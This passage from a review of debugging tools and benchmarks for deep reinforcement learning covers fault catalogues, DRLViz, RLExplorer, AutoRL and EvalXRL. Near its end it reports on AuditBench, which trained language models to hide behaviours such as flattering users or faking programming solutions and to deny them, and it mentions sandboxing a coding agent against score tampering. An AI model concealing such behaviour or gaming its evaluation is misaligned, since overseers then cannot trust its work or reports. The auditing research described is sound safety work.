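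In theory, value estimates can grow without limit when Q-learning uses a network, but this happened in only 0.9% of the experiments. The size of the network mattered much more. Small networks often learned values well short of the best they could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent all the intermediate values on the way to the solution, not just the final ones. Larger networks gave higher returns, even though they might be expected to overfit.

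Overfitting did occur. Returns rose with the number of samples, and too many training steps per sample reduced them. When the researchers used the exact solution to decide when to stop each round of training, returns improved modestly. Nobody could use that rule in a real task, but the result shows how much a better stopping rule might raise returns.

Constantly changing targets and the changing mix of training data, two commonly suspected problems, mattered less. Slowing the changes in the targets, which researchers often blamed for instability, generally delayed learning and slightly helped only the two smallest networks. The changing data mix also had little relation to returns.

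The weighting of states and actions in training did matter. When the algorithm was given a model of the environment, spreading the weight widely worked better than concentrating it on the current policy's behaviour. This fits the MountainCar result, where an agent with narrow experience had inaccurate values. The pattern was less simple when the algorithm learned from a replay memory. With the larger of two networks, the normalised return was 0.25 with even weighting, 0.39 with weighting by the current policy, and 0.49 with prioritised replay, which gives more weight to samples with large errors.

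Fu and colleagues also designed a weighting method that emphasizes large errors while keeping the data varied. It substantially improved TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on all three simulated robots they tried. Few studies on small environments go on to show an improvement in large ones. Fu and colleagues suggested using exact solutions to study overestimation in later work, and ShinRL, whose maze resembles theirs, makes this convenient.

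### How far exact values can reach

Listing every state is possible only in small environments. MountainCar's state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, so dividing each into 32 intervals gives 1,024 states. The same division would give about a million states for cart-pole, which has four numbers, and about $4 \times 10^{25}$ for a simulated running robot with 17. The values are exact only for the version with intervals, and coarse intervals may give the wrong answer for the continuous task. ShinEnv also needs the full rules of the environment, which a developer of a real robot does not have. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that checks its agents against exact solutions, also names computation and access to the rules as obstacles. As with bsuite, a diagnosis from a small task may not apply to a large one.

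Kitamura and Yonetani presented ShinRL at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop, and its uptake seems to have been modest. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) presents a benchmark called Pharos and contrasts it with bsuite and two other collections, but not with ShinRL. The OMRON SINIC X repository contains the workshop version, written in PyTorch, and a separate JAX version, so anyone repeating the case studies should check which one they are using.

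*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) extended exact solutions to more familiar tasks by introducing BRIDGE, which has complete tables for 155 popular benchmark environments. The tables show that in about two-thirds of them (104), an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51. Many benchmarks are therefore easier than they look, which PPO's scores alone could not have shown.

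### Recent work with known answers

Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) avoid the size limit in a different way in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*. They start with a value function and work out an environment for which it is optimal. This needs no table, so it works for continuous tasks such as robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors. They can then measure how far a policy is from the best possible one.

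No algorithm was best in every test. TD3 came closest to the optimum on an arm with random starting positions, but PPO was closest by a large margin when the start was fixed. PPO was also near the optimum on a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay, while the other four algorithms were far from it. An ordinary benchmark could have ranked the algorithms but could not have shown how close each was to the optimum. The method works only for environments built in this way, so a developer cannot use it to find the optimal values of an existing simulator.

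Exact values can also expose errors that do affect behaviour. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) uses a task in which an agent moves a point across a plane towards a goal. The exact value of a move is minus the distance that remains after it. The agent considers $K$ possible moves and takes the one its critic scores highest. When critics were trained by contrastive learning to match actions with the goals they lead to, the score of the chosen move rose with $K$ while its exact value fell, because more options made it more likely that a bad one had a high score. A critic trained with ordinary Q-learning targets did not have this problem.

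In games for two or more players, researchers can sometimes calculate a policy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) does this for five large games with hidden information. Across more than 7,000 training runs, algorithms designed for such games did not outperform general ones like PPO. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp to distinguish superhuman play from perfect play, since an agent can beat every human and still choose losing moves in some positions. Both measures evaluate the agent's policy but not its internal values.

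Where no exact solution exists, replaying a simulation can provide an approximate one. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) tested four critics for teams of firefighting agents. The critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variation. The researchers then replayed particular moments with each of an agent's 20 possible actions and compared the results with the credit the critic gave each action. The critics' errors were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action zero credit.

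In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, yet the critic still rated some actions higher than others. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Replays are noisier than exact values, and for one critic even 256 replays per action were too few to meet the researchers' own standard of precision.

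## DRLViz, Vizarel and RLExplorer: inspecting runs and finding faults

Exact values are available only for small or specially built environments, so most developers have to look for faults in the records of their own training runs. Tools such as DRLViz and Vizarel display these records so that a person can work out what is wrong. RLExplorer checks them automatically and reports a likely fault.

### Faults that developers report

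To find out what goes wrong in practice, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, read 761 questions and bug reports from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and GitHub, which hosts software projects. They left out ordinary coding errors, faults in the libraries and general neural network problems. That left 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types:

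| Part of the program | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Not moving it to the next step; missing the end of an episode; not resetting or closing it |
| Exploration | No exploration; a badly chosen exploration rate |
| Network updates | Wrong update rule; wrong network or weights updated; updates too frequent or too rare; wrong gradients |
| Output layer | Wrong kind of output; wrong activation function |

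Most of these faults don't stop the program. In one example, a cart-pole agent got stuck at a low reward and its developer couldn't see why. The agent always took the action its network rated highest, so it never explored. The accepted answer was to take a random action with probability $2^{-n/30}$ in episode $n$. This probability is 1 at the start, 0.5 after 30 episodes and 0.25 after 60.

Nikanjam and colleagues also surveyed 19 developers and researchers, who considered missing exploration the most critical fault. 89% had encountered it, and 63% rated it both serious and hard to deal with. Respondents were also familiar with forgetting to reset or close the environment, but most who had encountered this fault called it minor and easy to fix. The catalogue contains only 27 faults across 11 types, so it shows what kinds of fault occur but is weak evidence of how often they occur.

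Three respondents pointed out that the catalogue had no category for badly defined tasks and rewards. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) fill this gap with a larger catalogue in *μPRL*. They analysed 2,787 posts for mistakes made by people who use ready-made algorithms instead of writing their own. Their list includes rewards that are too rare or don't cover everything the agent might do, unsuitable discount factors, observations on very different scales and too little training. Pairs of researchers labelled each post, and their agreement before discussion was only 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so naming a fault is evidently difficult even for experts who have the code and other people's comments.

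### DRLViz: an agent's memory as a heat map

A recurrent agent's action depends on what its memory holds as well as what it sees. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a display for examining this memory. The agent in the paper has a 90-degree field of view and moves through a three-dimensional game. It must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and taking one out of order ends the episode. Its memory is a list of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, which the network updates at every step.

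DRLViz draws this memory as a heat map with one column per time step and one row per number. Orange means positive, blue means negative and grey means near zero. An episode can last 525 steps, so the heat map may contain 67,200 cells. To find the relevant ones, the user can select a period and sort the rows, for example by how much they changed. Timelines below the heat map show events from the simulator, such as when an item was in view, and the user can drag them over the heat map to look for rows that change at the same moments. The display also includes a map of the agent's path, a replay with optional saliency maps, and a plot that puts similar memory states close together.

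One timeline is meant to show the agent's uncertainty on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). It plots 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. But the agent has five actions, so even when it gives one of them a probability of 1, the variance is only 0.16 and the timeline shows 0.84. Users should therefore compare values from different moments and not read a single value as an absolute level of uncertainty.

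One expert used DRLViz to trace an error:

1. In the chart of action probabilities, the expert noticed that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row.
2. The replay showed the agent in a dead end, turning by up to 180 degrees to get out.
3. Another run of right turns appeared elsewhere in the episode, and the map showed that the agent had come back to the same dead end.
4. The expert concluded that the agent had not stored the dead end in its memory and therefore returned to it while searching for items.

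The repeated mistake is clear from the replay and the map, but the explanation is less certain. The memory could hold the dead end's position as a pattern across many rows, which a person looking for one distinctive row would miss. Linear probes like those used on the Sokoban agents could test this. The agent might also remember the dead end but fail to use the information. The expert suggested that agents meet fewer dead ends as they improve and may forget how to escape them, but Jaunet and colleagues did not test this by retraining the agent with more dead ends.

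Another expert found a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards, and interpreted it as recording whether the agent had seen that item. In other episodes, the row also responded to the red armour. The expert revised the explanation to "has seen an armour", and added that the row also seemed to record whether the agent had collected the green one. Comparing episodes can rule out a first guess, but it cannot show whether the row affects the agent's actions.

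Only three experts evaluated DRLViz. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration, explored the data for 35 minutes and answered questions. One of them had designed the agent and the task and helped to build DRLViz. The experts found the tool useful for explaining behaviour, though all three had trouble with the zoom. They independently concluded that the agent concentrates on one item at a time. Nobody measured whether this conclusion was correct or whether the experts would have reached it as quickly from ordinary videos. Jaunet and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses to test outside the tool.

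The researchers did carry out one intervention, on an agent with a memory of 512 numbers in an easier task. When they kept the most active half of the numbers and set the rest to zero, average survival fell only from 504 steps to 494. Much of the memory was therefore unnecessary for that task. But they don't report a comparison in which they kept the least active half instead, so the test doesn't show that the brightest rows are the important ones.

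### Vizarel and other displays

Vizarel links the agent's behaviour to the data it learns from. In *Vizarel*, Deshpande and Schneider (2020) described a prototype that a developer can connect to a training program with two lines of code. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) later described a fuller version.

Vizarel plots states, actions and rewards over time. Pointing at a moment in a plot shows an image of the environment at that moment, which helps when the agent's input is a list of angles and speeds. If the reward has several components, Vizarel can plot each one separately. It also shows the replay memory as a cloud of points, one for each recorded step, with similar steps close together. Larger points have a larger temporal-difference (TD) error, also called the Bellman error of a single step. Selecting a point opens the trajectory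 it came from, and selecting a group shows the distribution of its actions or rewards.

Deshpande and colleagues demonstrate this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot trained with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm. The TD error varied widely along a trajectory, which they took as a sign that the critic was overestimating values. They suggested switching to an algorithm designed to prevent that. However, the trajectory plot shows only the size of the error, so overestimates and underestimates look the same. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for DQN, would be a better test. They don't report retraining the robot with the suggested algorithm or running a user study.

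According to Jaunet and colleagues, DQNViz shows a DQN agent's training, from an overview of the whole run down to single trajectories, where it marks which actions were random. *AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) reports that DRLIVE lets users alter the agent's inputs to diagnose the network.

There is less evidence that DRLViz and Vizarel help developers than that selected video clips help lay viewers. Researchers have tested such clips on dozens of people at a time. Experts are harder to recruit, but a small study can still measure whether participants find a fault if the researchers know what it is.

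### RLExplorer: turning training records into warnings

In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) wanted to free developers from watching plots. They started from Nikanjam and colleagues' catalogue of faults, identified symptoms each fault might produce during training, and wrote checks for those symptoms. They also adapted existing neural network checks of weights, biases, activations, gradients and losses.

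The developer chooses which checks to run and how often. RLExplorer collects rewards, states, actions and network data while the agent trains. It can't detect some quantities, such as the exploration rate, so the developer passes these to it with a function call. Some checks apply only to the early or late part of training, because behaviour that is normal while an agent explores may be a bad sign near the end. The table shows several checks with their default limits.

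| What RLExplorer examines | When it warns | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for a fixed batch of states | They change too much between two updates (KL divergence of 0.1 or more) | New experience differs sharply from earlier experience |
| Exploration rate | It changes too abruptly (second derivative above 0.22) | A badly set or updated exploration parameter |
| Actions | More than 10 identical actions in one episode | The agent is stuck in a poor habit |
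| Outputs when parts of the network are switched off at random | Their average standard deviation is above 0.5 | Too little exploration, or wrong gradients |
| Q-learning targets | They differ from RLExplorer's own calculation | A mistake in the formula |

Policy entropy, the measure of randomness that soft actor-critic rewards, provides a good example of a check. In state $s$ it equals:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

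The entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ when four actions are equally likely and 0 when the agent always takes the same action. It should start high and fall as the agent learns. RLExplorer fits a straight line to the entropy values from the first 20% of episodes and warns if the slope is above 0.1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four successive entropy measurements are 1.35, 1.30, 1.20 and 1.15. The slope is −0.07, so RLExplorer gives no warning. In another run, the measurements are 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.00. The slope is 0.13, and RLExplorer reports abnormal entropy, with an explanation and advice. Bouchoucha and colleagues associate an unexpected rise with an agent that has stopped exploring and considers only immediate rewards, so the developer might check the exploration settings and the discount factor.

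The result depends on how often the program takes measurements. If it measured the second run twice as often, the slope per measurement would be about 0.065, and the warning would disappear. The published list of checks also seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a slope above 0.1 as the sign of both rising and stagnating entropy.

### Tests on faulty programs and on developers

Bouchoucha and colleagues first tried RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, which contained 12 known faults. It correctly diagnosed 10 of them (83%) and added 16% to the running time on average. It missed a wrong calculation of discounted rewards, though it warned that the agent's uncertainty was not falling and that its rewards were far from the maximum. It also missed the lack of activation functions in a network for Pong, a fault it has no check for.

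The rate may be too optimistic for new programs. Six of the 11 programs come from posts that Nikanjam and colleagues list as examples of their fault types, and RLExplorer's checks are based on that catalogue. RLExplorer found four of the five faults in the other programs, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Nine of the 11 programs were for cart-pole. All ten successes involved DQN or a closely related algorithm. The fault RLExplorer missed, wrong discounted rewards, was in the only program that used a different kind of algorithm.

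Nikanjam and colleagues' tool, DRLinter, checks a DQN program's code without running it. It turns the code into a diagram of components and looks for missing or wrong parts, such as an environment that never moves to its next step. On six real programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. DRLinter can catch an omission before training begins, but RLExplorer can also detect problems that appear only during training. Both tools found the badly chosen exploration rate in the Pong program and missed its activation fault.

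The second evaluation involved 15 people with experience in deep reinforcement learning. Bouchoucha and colleagues put five faults into a DQN program for cart-pole. Two concerned the networks' initial weights and biases, two concerned the target network, and the last made the exploration rate fall too fast. Participants had 15 minutes to find the faults by hand, then 10 more with RLExplorer.

| | By hand | With RLExplorer |
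|---|---|---|
| Faults diagnosed per person | 0.87 | 3.13 |
| Average time per diagnosis | 427 seconds | 216 seconds |
| People who found no faults | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Participants therefore diagnosed 3.6 times as many faults with RLExplorer. Everyone worked by hand first, so they knew the program better when they used the tool. The study had no control group that continued by hand, which would have shown how much this mattered. At their earlier rate, participants would have diagnosed about 0.6 more faults in the extra 10 minutes, so familiarity probably explains only a small part of the difference.

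The task was also easier than real debugging because the researchers had marked the location of every fault. Participants only had to say what was wrong there, and didn't have to repair the program or train a better agent. All five faults were of kinds that RLExplorer checks for. The study shows that RLExplorer's warnings help people identify such faults, but not that they help anyone find an unfamiliar fault in a large program.

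### False alarms and ageing tools

RLExplorer sometimes gave warnings about problems that the Stack Overflow posts didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues checked these by hand and found them generally related to the main fault. When exploration was missing, for example, RLExplorer also reported abnormal entropy and high uncertainty. They acknowledge that they have no reliable false-alarm rate, which they could get by running the tool on programs known to be correct.

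Some of the limits are likely to cause false alarms in certain tasks. The limit of 10 identical actions would have caught the agent turning right in its dead end, but it would also flag a car that correctly keeps its speed on an empty motorway. Another check warns if the exploration rate doesn't change steadily in one direction, so it would flag the bsuite example agent that deliberately keeps its rate constant. The checks on the target network don't apply to PPO, which doesn't have one. Developers can change the limits, switch checks off or write new ones, but a beginner may not know which defaults are wrong for a task.

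One symptom can also have several causes. Fluctuating entropy, for example, may come from too high a learning rate or from something else that makes learning unstable. A warning is therefore a hypothesis, like a pattern in a saliency map, and the developer has to test it by changing the suspected setting and seeing whether the problem disappears.

Tools and test programs also go out of date. DRLinter handles only programs written with OpenAI Gym and TensorFlow. Nikanjam and colleagues took their examples from users of four libraries. By 2024, Thomas and colleagues found that one of these libraries, Tensorforce, was no longer maintained and another, Keras-rl, had not been updated since November 2019. Bouchoucha and colleagues had to replace outdated packages and move some programs from TensorFlow to PyTorch to run old examples from Stack Overflow.

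### Faults that the learning curve hides

Some faults leave no symptom in the agent's learning. Robot simulators often run in a separate program or on a separate machine from the training code, and data can change in transit. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) altered observations, actions, rewards and episode endings in four simulated tasks, for example by replacing a value with the one from the previous step. They changed anything from a single value to every value of one kind.

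When up to 10% of the values were altered, requiring a minimum improvement in the return caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the minimum-improvement check caught only 33% to 48%. On Pendulum, setting all rewards to zero made the logged return the best possible, although the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

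Their remedy is a step ledger, which keeps one record of what the environment receives and sends and another for the trainer, then compares the two step by step. It caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it and identified the first altered value. In principle it had to catch them, because these faults are by definition differences between the two records. More usefully, it raised no alarm in 81 runs without such a fault and added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum. Gou and Lu note that checks for impossible or out-of-range numbers would miss an old or rounded value. The ledger can't detect missing exploration or a mistake inside the environment.

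Most of the faults that did not show up in the curves did little harm to the policy. Of 728 such runs, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. The faults often made the records wrong, which matters when researchers compare algorithms. For example, in one mode of version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, the statistics left out the first reward of every episode after the first in each environment. Version 1.4 corrected this.

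### Debugging the training of language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face some new faults. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examined 7,075 issues and discussions about seven training frameworks and found 48 reports of training failures. In 23, the user described a collapse or divergence without naming a cause. In another 12, the user named a mismatch between the program that generates the model's responses and the program that trains it, a fault type missing from the 2021 catalogue. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text.

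*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a live dashboard for training coding agents that shows why each attempt at a task ended. If the reward drops, a developer can check for a technical failure before suspecting the learning algorithm. In one run, 94.1% of 34,816 attempts finished normally. The system classed timeouts and set-up failures as noise and kept them from affecting training. *UNIPO* (2026) draws training measurements as rings around a circle, so that users can compare several at the same step.

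Language models can now do some of the debugging. In *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), four agents monitor the training figures, the model's responses, its test results and technical efficiency during a live run. When one reports a problem, three other agents diagnose it independently, inspect the code, run tests that need little compute and criticise each other's proposals before voting. A coordinating agent decides whether to apply the recommended change, either while training continues or by restarting from a saved copy.

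Fixed rules still trigger an investigation in clear cases, such as a calculation that produces an invalid number. For ambiguous signs, the agents use context. If entropy falls, for instance, they check the progress of training to decide whether the model has collapsed or is settling on good answers, a distinction that can't be made with RLExplorer's fixed limits.

In one experiment, AutoRL supervised the training of a coding model for 14.7 days and fixed 11 failures that had interrupted the run. The share of software tasks the model solved at the first attempt rose from 52.29% to 65.13%. In another experiment, with the small model Qwen3-4B, AutoRL produced better results than both a fixed training plan and a general-purpose agent on all nine benchmarks. In one such run, its agents made 131 initial proposals, which led to 20 changes that all refined the existing method. None of the three proposals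 to redesign the learning rule went ahead.

Recovering an interrupted run is direct evidence of a repair. Higher benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis, because a change can improve training even if the agents misdiagnosed the original problem. Planting known faults, as Bouchoucha and colleagues did for their human participants, would test the diagnoses separately from the benefits of extra tuning.

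## EvalXRL: judging explanations by whether they help repair an agent

Researchers can plant faults to test both debugging programs and explanation methods. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose EvalXRL, a benchmark that would score each explanation method by how much it helps a coding agent repair a broken reinforcement learning agent. They argue that existing standards rest on other ideas of understanding: feeling that one understands something, having a simpler model that gives similar results, or being able to predict what it will do. They think people understand a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks.

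### Whether users feel they understand

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand a system. Its questionnaire asks, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the user's goals. In a test, eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, a large but only marginally significant difference.

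Some of the bad explanations contained false statements, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details, flaws that are easier to notice than falsehood. A user who doesn't know how an agent works may be fully satisfied with a detailed but false explanation. Hoffman and colleagues don't consider satisfaction sufficient and recommend separately measuring what users understand and how well they perform with the system, so the criticism applies mainly to studies that use satisfaction ratings alone.

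### Whether the explanation is faithful

Faithfulness tests usually need no human participants. As Cheng and colleagues describe, researchers commonly alter the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance falls. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, provide standard software for such tests, with six games and seven methods that rank the features of a state by importance. Four of its scores measure faithfulness:

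| Score | Change to the input | What the program measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the most important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | Low |
| AUM | Set the least important features to zero | How often the agent keeps its action | High |
| PGI | Add slight noise to the most important features | Change in the network's output | High |
| PGU | Add slight noise to the least important features | Change in the network's output | Low |

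The program repeats each test with different numbers of altered features and combines the results. A fifth score measures stability by dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. If a 1% change in the state alters the explanation by 5%, the ratio is 5. Low ratios are better, although an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score even if it were wrong.

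In the four games with numerical inputs, the best method on seven of the eight AIM and AUM scores was TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed themselves. It fits a large set of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for the trees. Its results with noise were only average. The scores for cart-pole show how far the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Method | AIM (low is better) | AUM (high is better) | PGI (high is better) | PGU (low is better) |
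|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP was clearly the best of the three when the program set features to zero. But slight noise in the features it ranked as unimportant changed the network's output more than noise in those it ranked as important. TabularLIME did well with noise, but the agent kept its action more often when the program zeroed the "important" features than when it zeroed the "unimportant" ones. A researcher who used only one kind of test could therefore call either method faithful or unfaithful, depending on the test.

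Xiong and colleagues fault the tests that use noise, because small changes in different directions can affect a complex network very differently. Setting features to zero is also questionable. In cart-pole, a zero means an upright pole or a motionless cart, so the agent receives false information instead of none.

Results can also differ between benchmarks. On Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method beat SARFA on three of the four scores in *XRL-Bench*, but SARFA was well ahead in Huber and colleagues' test with black pixels. The two tests used different agents and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a faithfulness score means little without the details of the test.

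### Whether people can predict the agent

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. They illustrate their measures with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. For the teamwork measures, a person may control one of the farmers.

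| Purpose | Measure | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action | Will the soldier move north? | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Debugging | Predicting the goal | Is it protecting the farmer or only killing skeletons? | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| Debugging | Predicting the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the nearest bridge? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
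| Debugging | Finding a change that would alter the action | Would it act differently if the farmer were three squares closer? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Debugging | Time taken | How long does a participant need to answer? | Very noisy |
| Teamwork | Completing the task | What score do the soldier and farmer reach together? | A team may succeed without explanations |
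| Teamwork | Conflict | How often do they get in each other's way? | Difficult to measure |
| Teamwork | Time taken | How quickly do they finish? | Very noisy, and speed may not reflect the explanation's quality |

Each prediction test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. If participants must predict the next action, for example, an explanation that mentions that action gives away the answer.

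Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a baseline without an explanation, and suggest that a plain statement of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as one. In Towers and colleagues' study of Ms. Pac-Man agents, people identified an agent's goal less often with the saliency map than with such a statement.

### How an explanation can pass one test and fail another

The standards can conflict. For example, the next-action statement was true and participants rated it highly, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal.

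A person may also predict an agent's behavior correctly without being able to repair the agent. Someone who has watched a robotaxi brake too hard near fifty cyclists can probably predict what it will do near the next one, but may not know what to change.

Outside reinforcement learning, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on models with known bugs. Methods that highlight important features could reveal that a model relied on the background of an image, but they could not reliably distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. In a study of 54 people, participants recognised a defective model mainly from its predictions, even when they also had explanations. A study that counted only correct answers might therefore have credited the explanations for what people learned from the predictions.

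Xiong and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation did lead to a repair. Computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* attacked twice before using a special skill, while expert players use it after one attack. TabularSHAP indicated that the main reason for the delay was an input marking the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the interface, which failed to recognise that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence.

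In this case, the explanation led to a repair, but the researchers don't report how long engineers would have needed without TabularSHAP. Checking the list of available skills might have revealed the same bug. EvalXRL is meant to provide this comparison.

### Giving a coding agent something to repair

In EvalXRL, Rachum and colleagues replace the developer with a "coder", a language model with access to a computer. The coder receives a broken agent, the environment's source code and a "dossier" of papers, code, documentation and analysis tools for one explanation method. It can run experiments, change settings and retrain the agent before submitting a repair.

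It can also use the explanation method as often as its budget allows. For example, it might request a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards, infer that the agent may undervalue distant rewards, and then request another breakdown from a different starting position. Most evaluations give people a fixed set of explanations, but a developer would normally use one result to decide what to look at next.

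The coder works in a sandbox without internet access, so it can't look up the solution. A separate sandbox runs the repaired agent and calculates its score. The coder can't change this second sandbox, so it can't tamper with the result.

The researchers plan to use three main environments:

- Treasure Grid has 6 by 6 squares, with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that cost 5.
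- Datacenter Cooling requires the agent to keep servers at a safe temperature while limiting energy use and wear.
- Traffic Light Control requires it to set the signals at several intersections.

One planned fault in Treasure Grid is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Suppose the agent must choose between a small treasure now and a large one two steps later. With a factor of 0.99, the large treasure is worth $10 \times 0.99^2 = 9.80$ points. With 0.3, it is worth only $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.90$, so the agent takes the small one.

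Another fault makes a temperature sensor in the datacenter read 5°C too high. In a third, the code is correct, but the traffic agent trained in light traffic and now has to handle rush hour. The researchers based the faults partly on catalogues of real ones, including the one by Nikanjam and colleagues.

An explanation may help much more with some of these faults than with others. Rachum and colleagues say that diagnosing them requires reasoning about behaviour as well as reading code, but a capable coder might just notice the 0.3 and replace it. The traffic fault can't be spotted this way, so it looks like a better test of explanations.

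### The repair score

The score compares the repaired agent's performance, $P_{\text{post}}$, with the performance of the broken agent and of an intact one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

The main version sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points, the intact agent 100 and the repaired agent 76. The repair recovers 56 of the 80 missing points, so the score is 0.70. If the agent earns 60 points after the coder repairs it without an explanation method, the score is 0.50, so the method's gain is 0.20.

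The subtraction matters because a good coder may repair many agents unaided. It also makes easy faults a poor test of explanation methods. If the coder scores 0.95 without help, no method can gain more than 0.05.

The coder doesn't have to say what was wrong, because the researchers expect that judging whether it found the cause would be subjective. It could therefore get a high score by retraining the agent with standard settings, without finding the fault. The researchers acknowledge that a method could raise the score without improving understanding.

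### Two controls and three hypotheses

In the lower control, the coder works without an explanation method. In the upper control, which the researchers call a cheat oracle, the coder receives a description of the fault. If the coder scores 0.50 without help and 0.90 with the description, a method that raises its score to 0.70 provides half the benefit of knowing the fault. A method could also score above the upper control if its explanation makes the repair easier than the description does.

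The first hypothesis is that different methods will help with different faults. For example, a reward breakdown might help most with a badly chosen reward, and a saliency map with a faulty sensor. If so, a single ranking of methods would be misleading. The results could also show that no method helps much, or that the same methods help most with every fault.

The researchers also expect the coder with the description to score well but sometimes below 1, because implementing a repair can be harder than finding the cause. The gap would show how much of the difficulty remains after diagnosis.

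Their most surprising hypothesis is that at least one method will make the coder do worse on at least one fault than it does without help. This could happen if an explanation is true but irrelevant to the cause. With the faulty temperature sensor, a reward breakdown might correctly show high energy costs. If the coder responded by increasing the penalty for energy use, it would be changing the reward to compensate for a bad sensor, and the agent might then cool the servers too little.

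To detect such harm, the researchers will also report scores below 0. If the broken agent earns 20 points and the "repaired" one earns 12, the unrestricted score is $-8/80 = -0.10$. Some methods will fall below the baseline by chance, so the researchers plan to run every combination of method and fault at least six times and correct for the number of comparisons.

Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL in August 2026 as a design without results. They named a pilot as the next step, but no pilot results seem to have appeared by early December.

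### Objections to the design

A language model reads a long table of numbers differently from how a person looks at a picture, so the researchers plan to compare the coder's results with the judgements of about 12 people who have software experience. Until then, they regard EvalXRL as a filter, because they think a method that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person. This is doubtful for visual methods. Video was the best explanation in Towers and colleagues' study, but a coder that handles video badly might get nothing from it. The results would still matter to developers who leave debugging to language models.

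Injected faults may also differ from those developers encounter. The planned set leaves out data-processing errors and differences between the software versions used for training and deployment. Real bug reports would be more representative, but many depend on project-specific details that are hard to reproduce. The language model's training data may also have included similar bugs, so the planned set includes new combinations of faults.

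Packaging is harder to separate from the method. Two competent dossiers on the same method might lead to different scores because they contain different examples or display tools, so a method's inventor could improve its score by writing better documentation. Rachum and colleagues propose publishing all the dossiers and testing a short and a long version of each. This would show how much packaging matters, but each score would still measure the method and its dossier together.

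### Warnings from audits of language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has already tested whether tools help AI investigators find hidden behaviours in language models. The researchers trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or faking solutions to programming problems, and not to confess to it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

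| What the investigator could use | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
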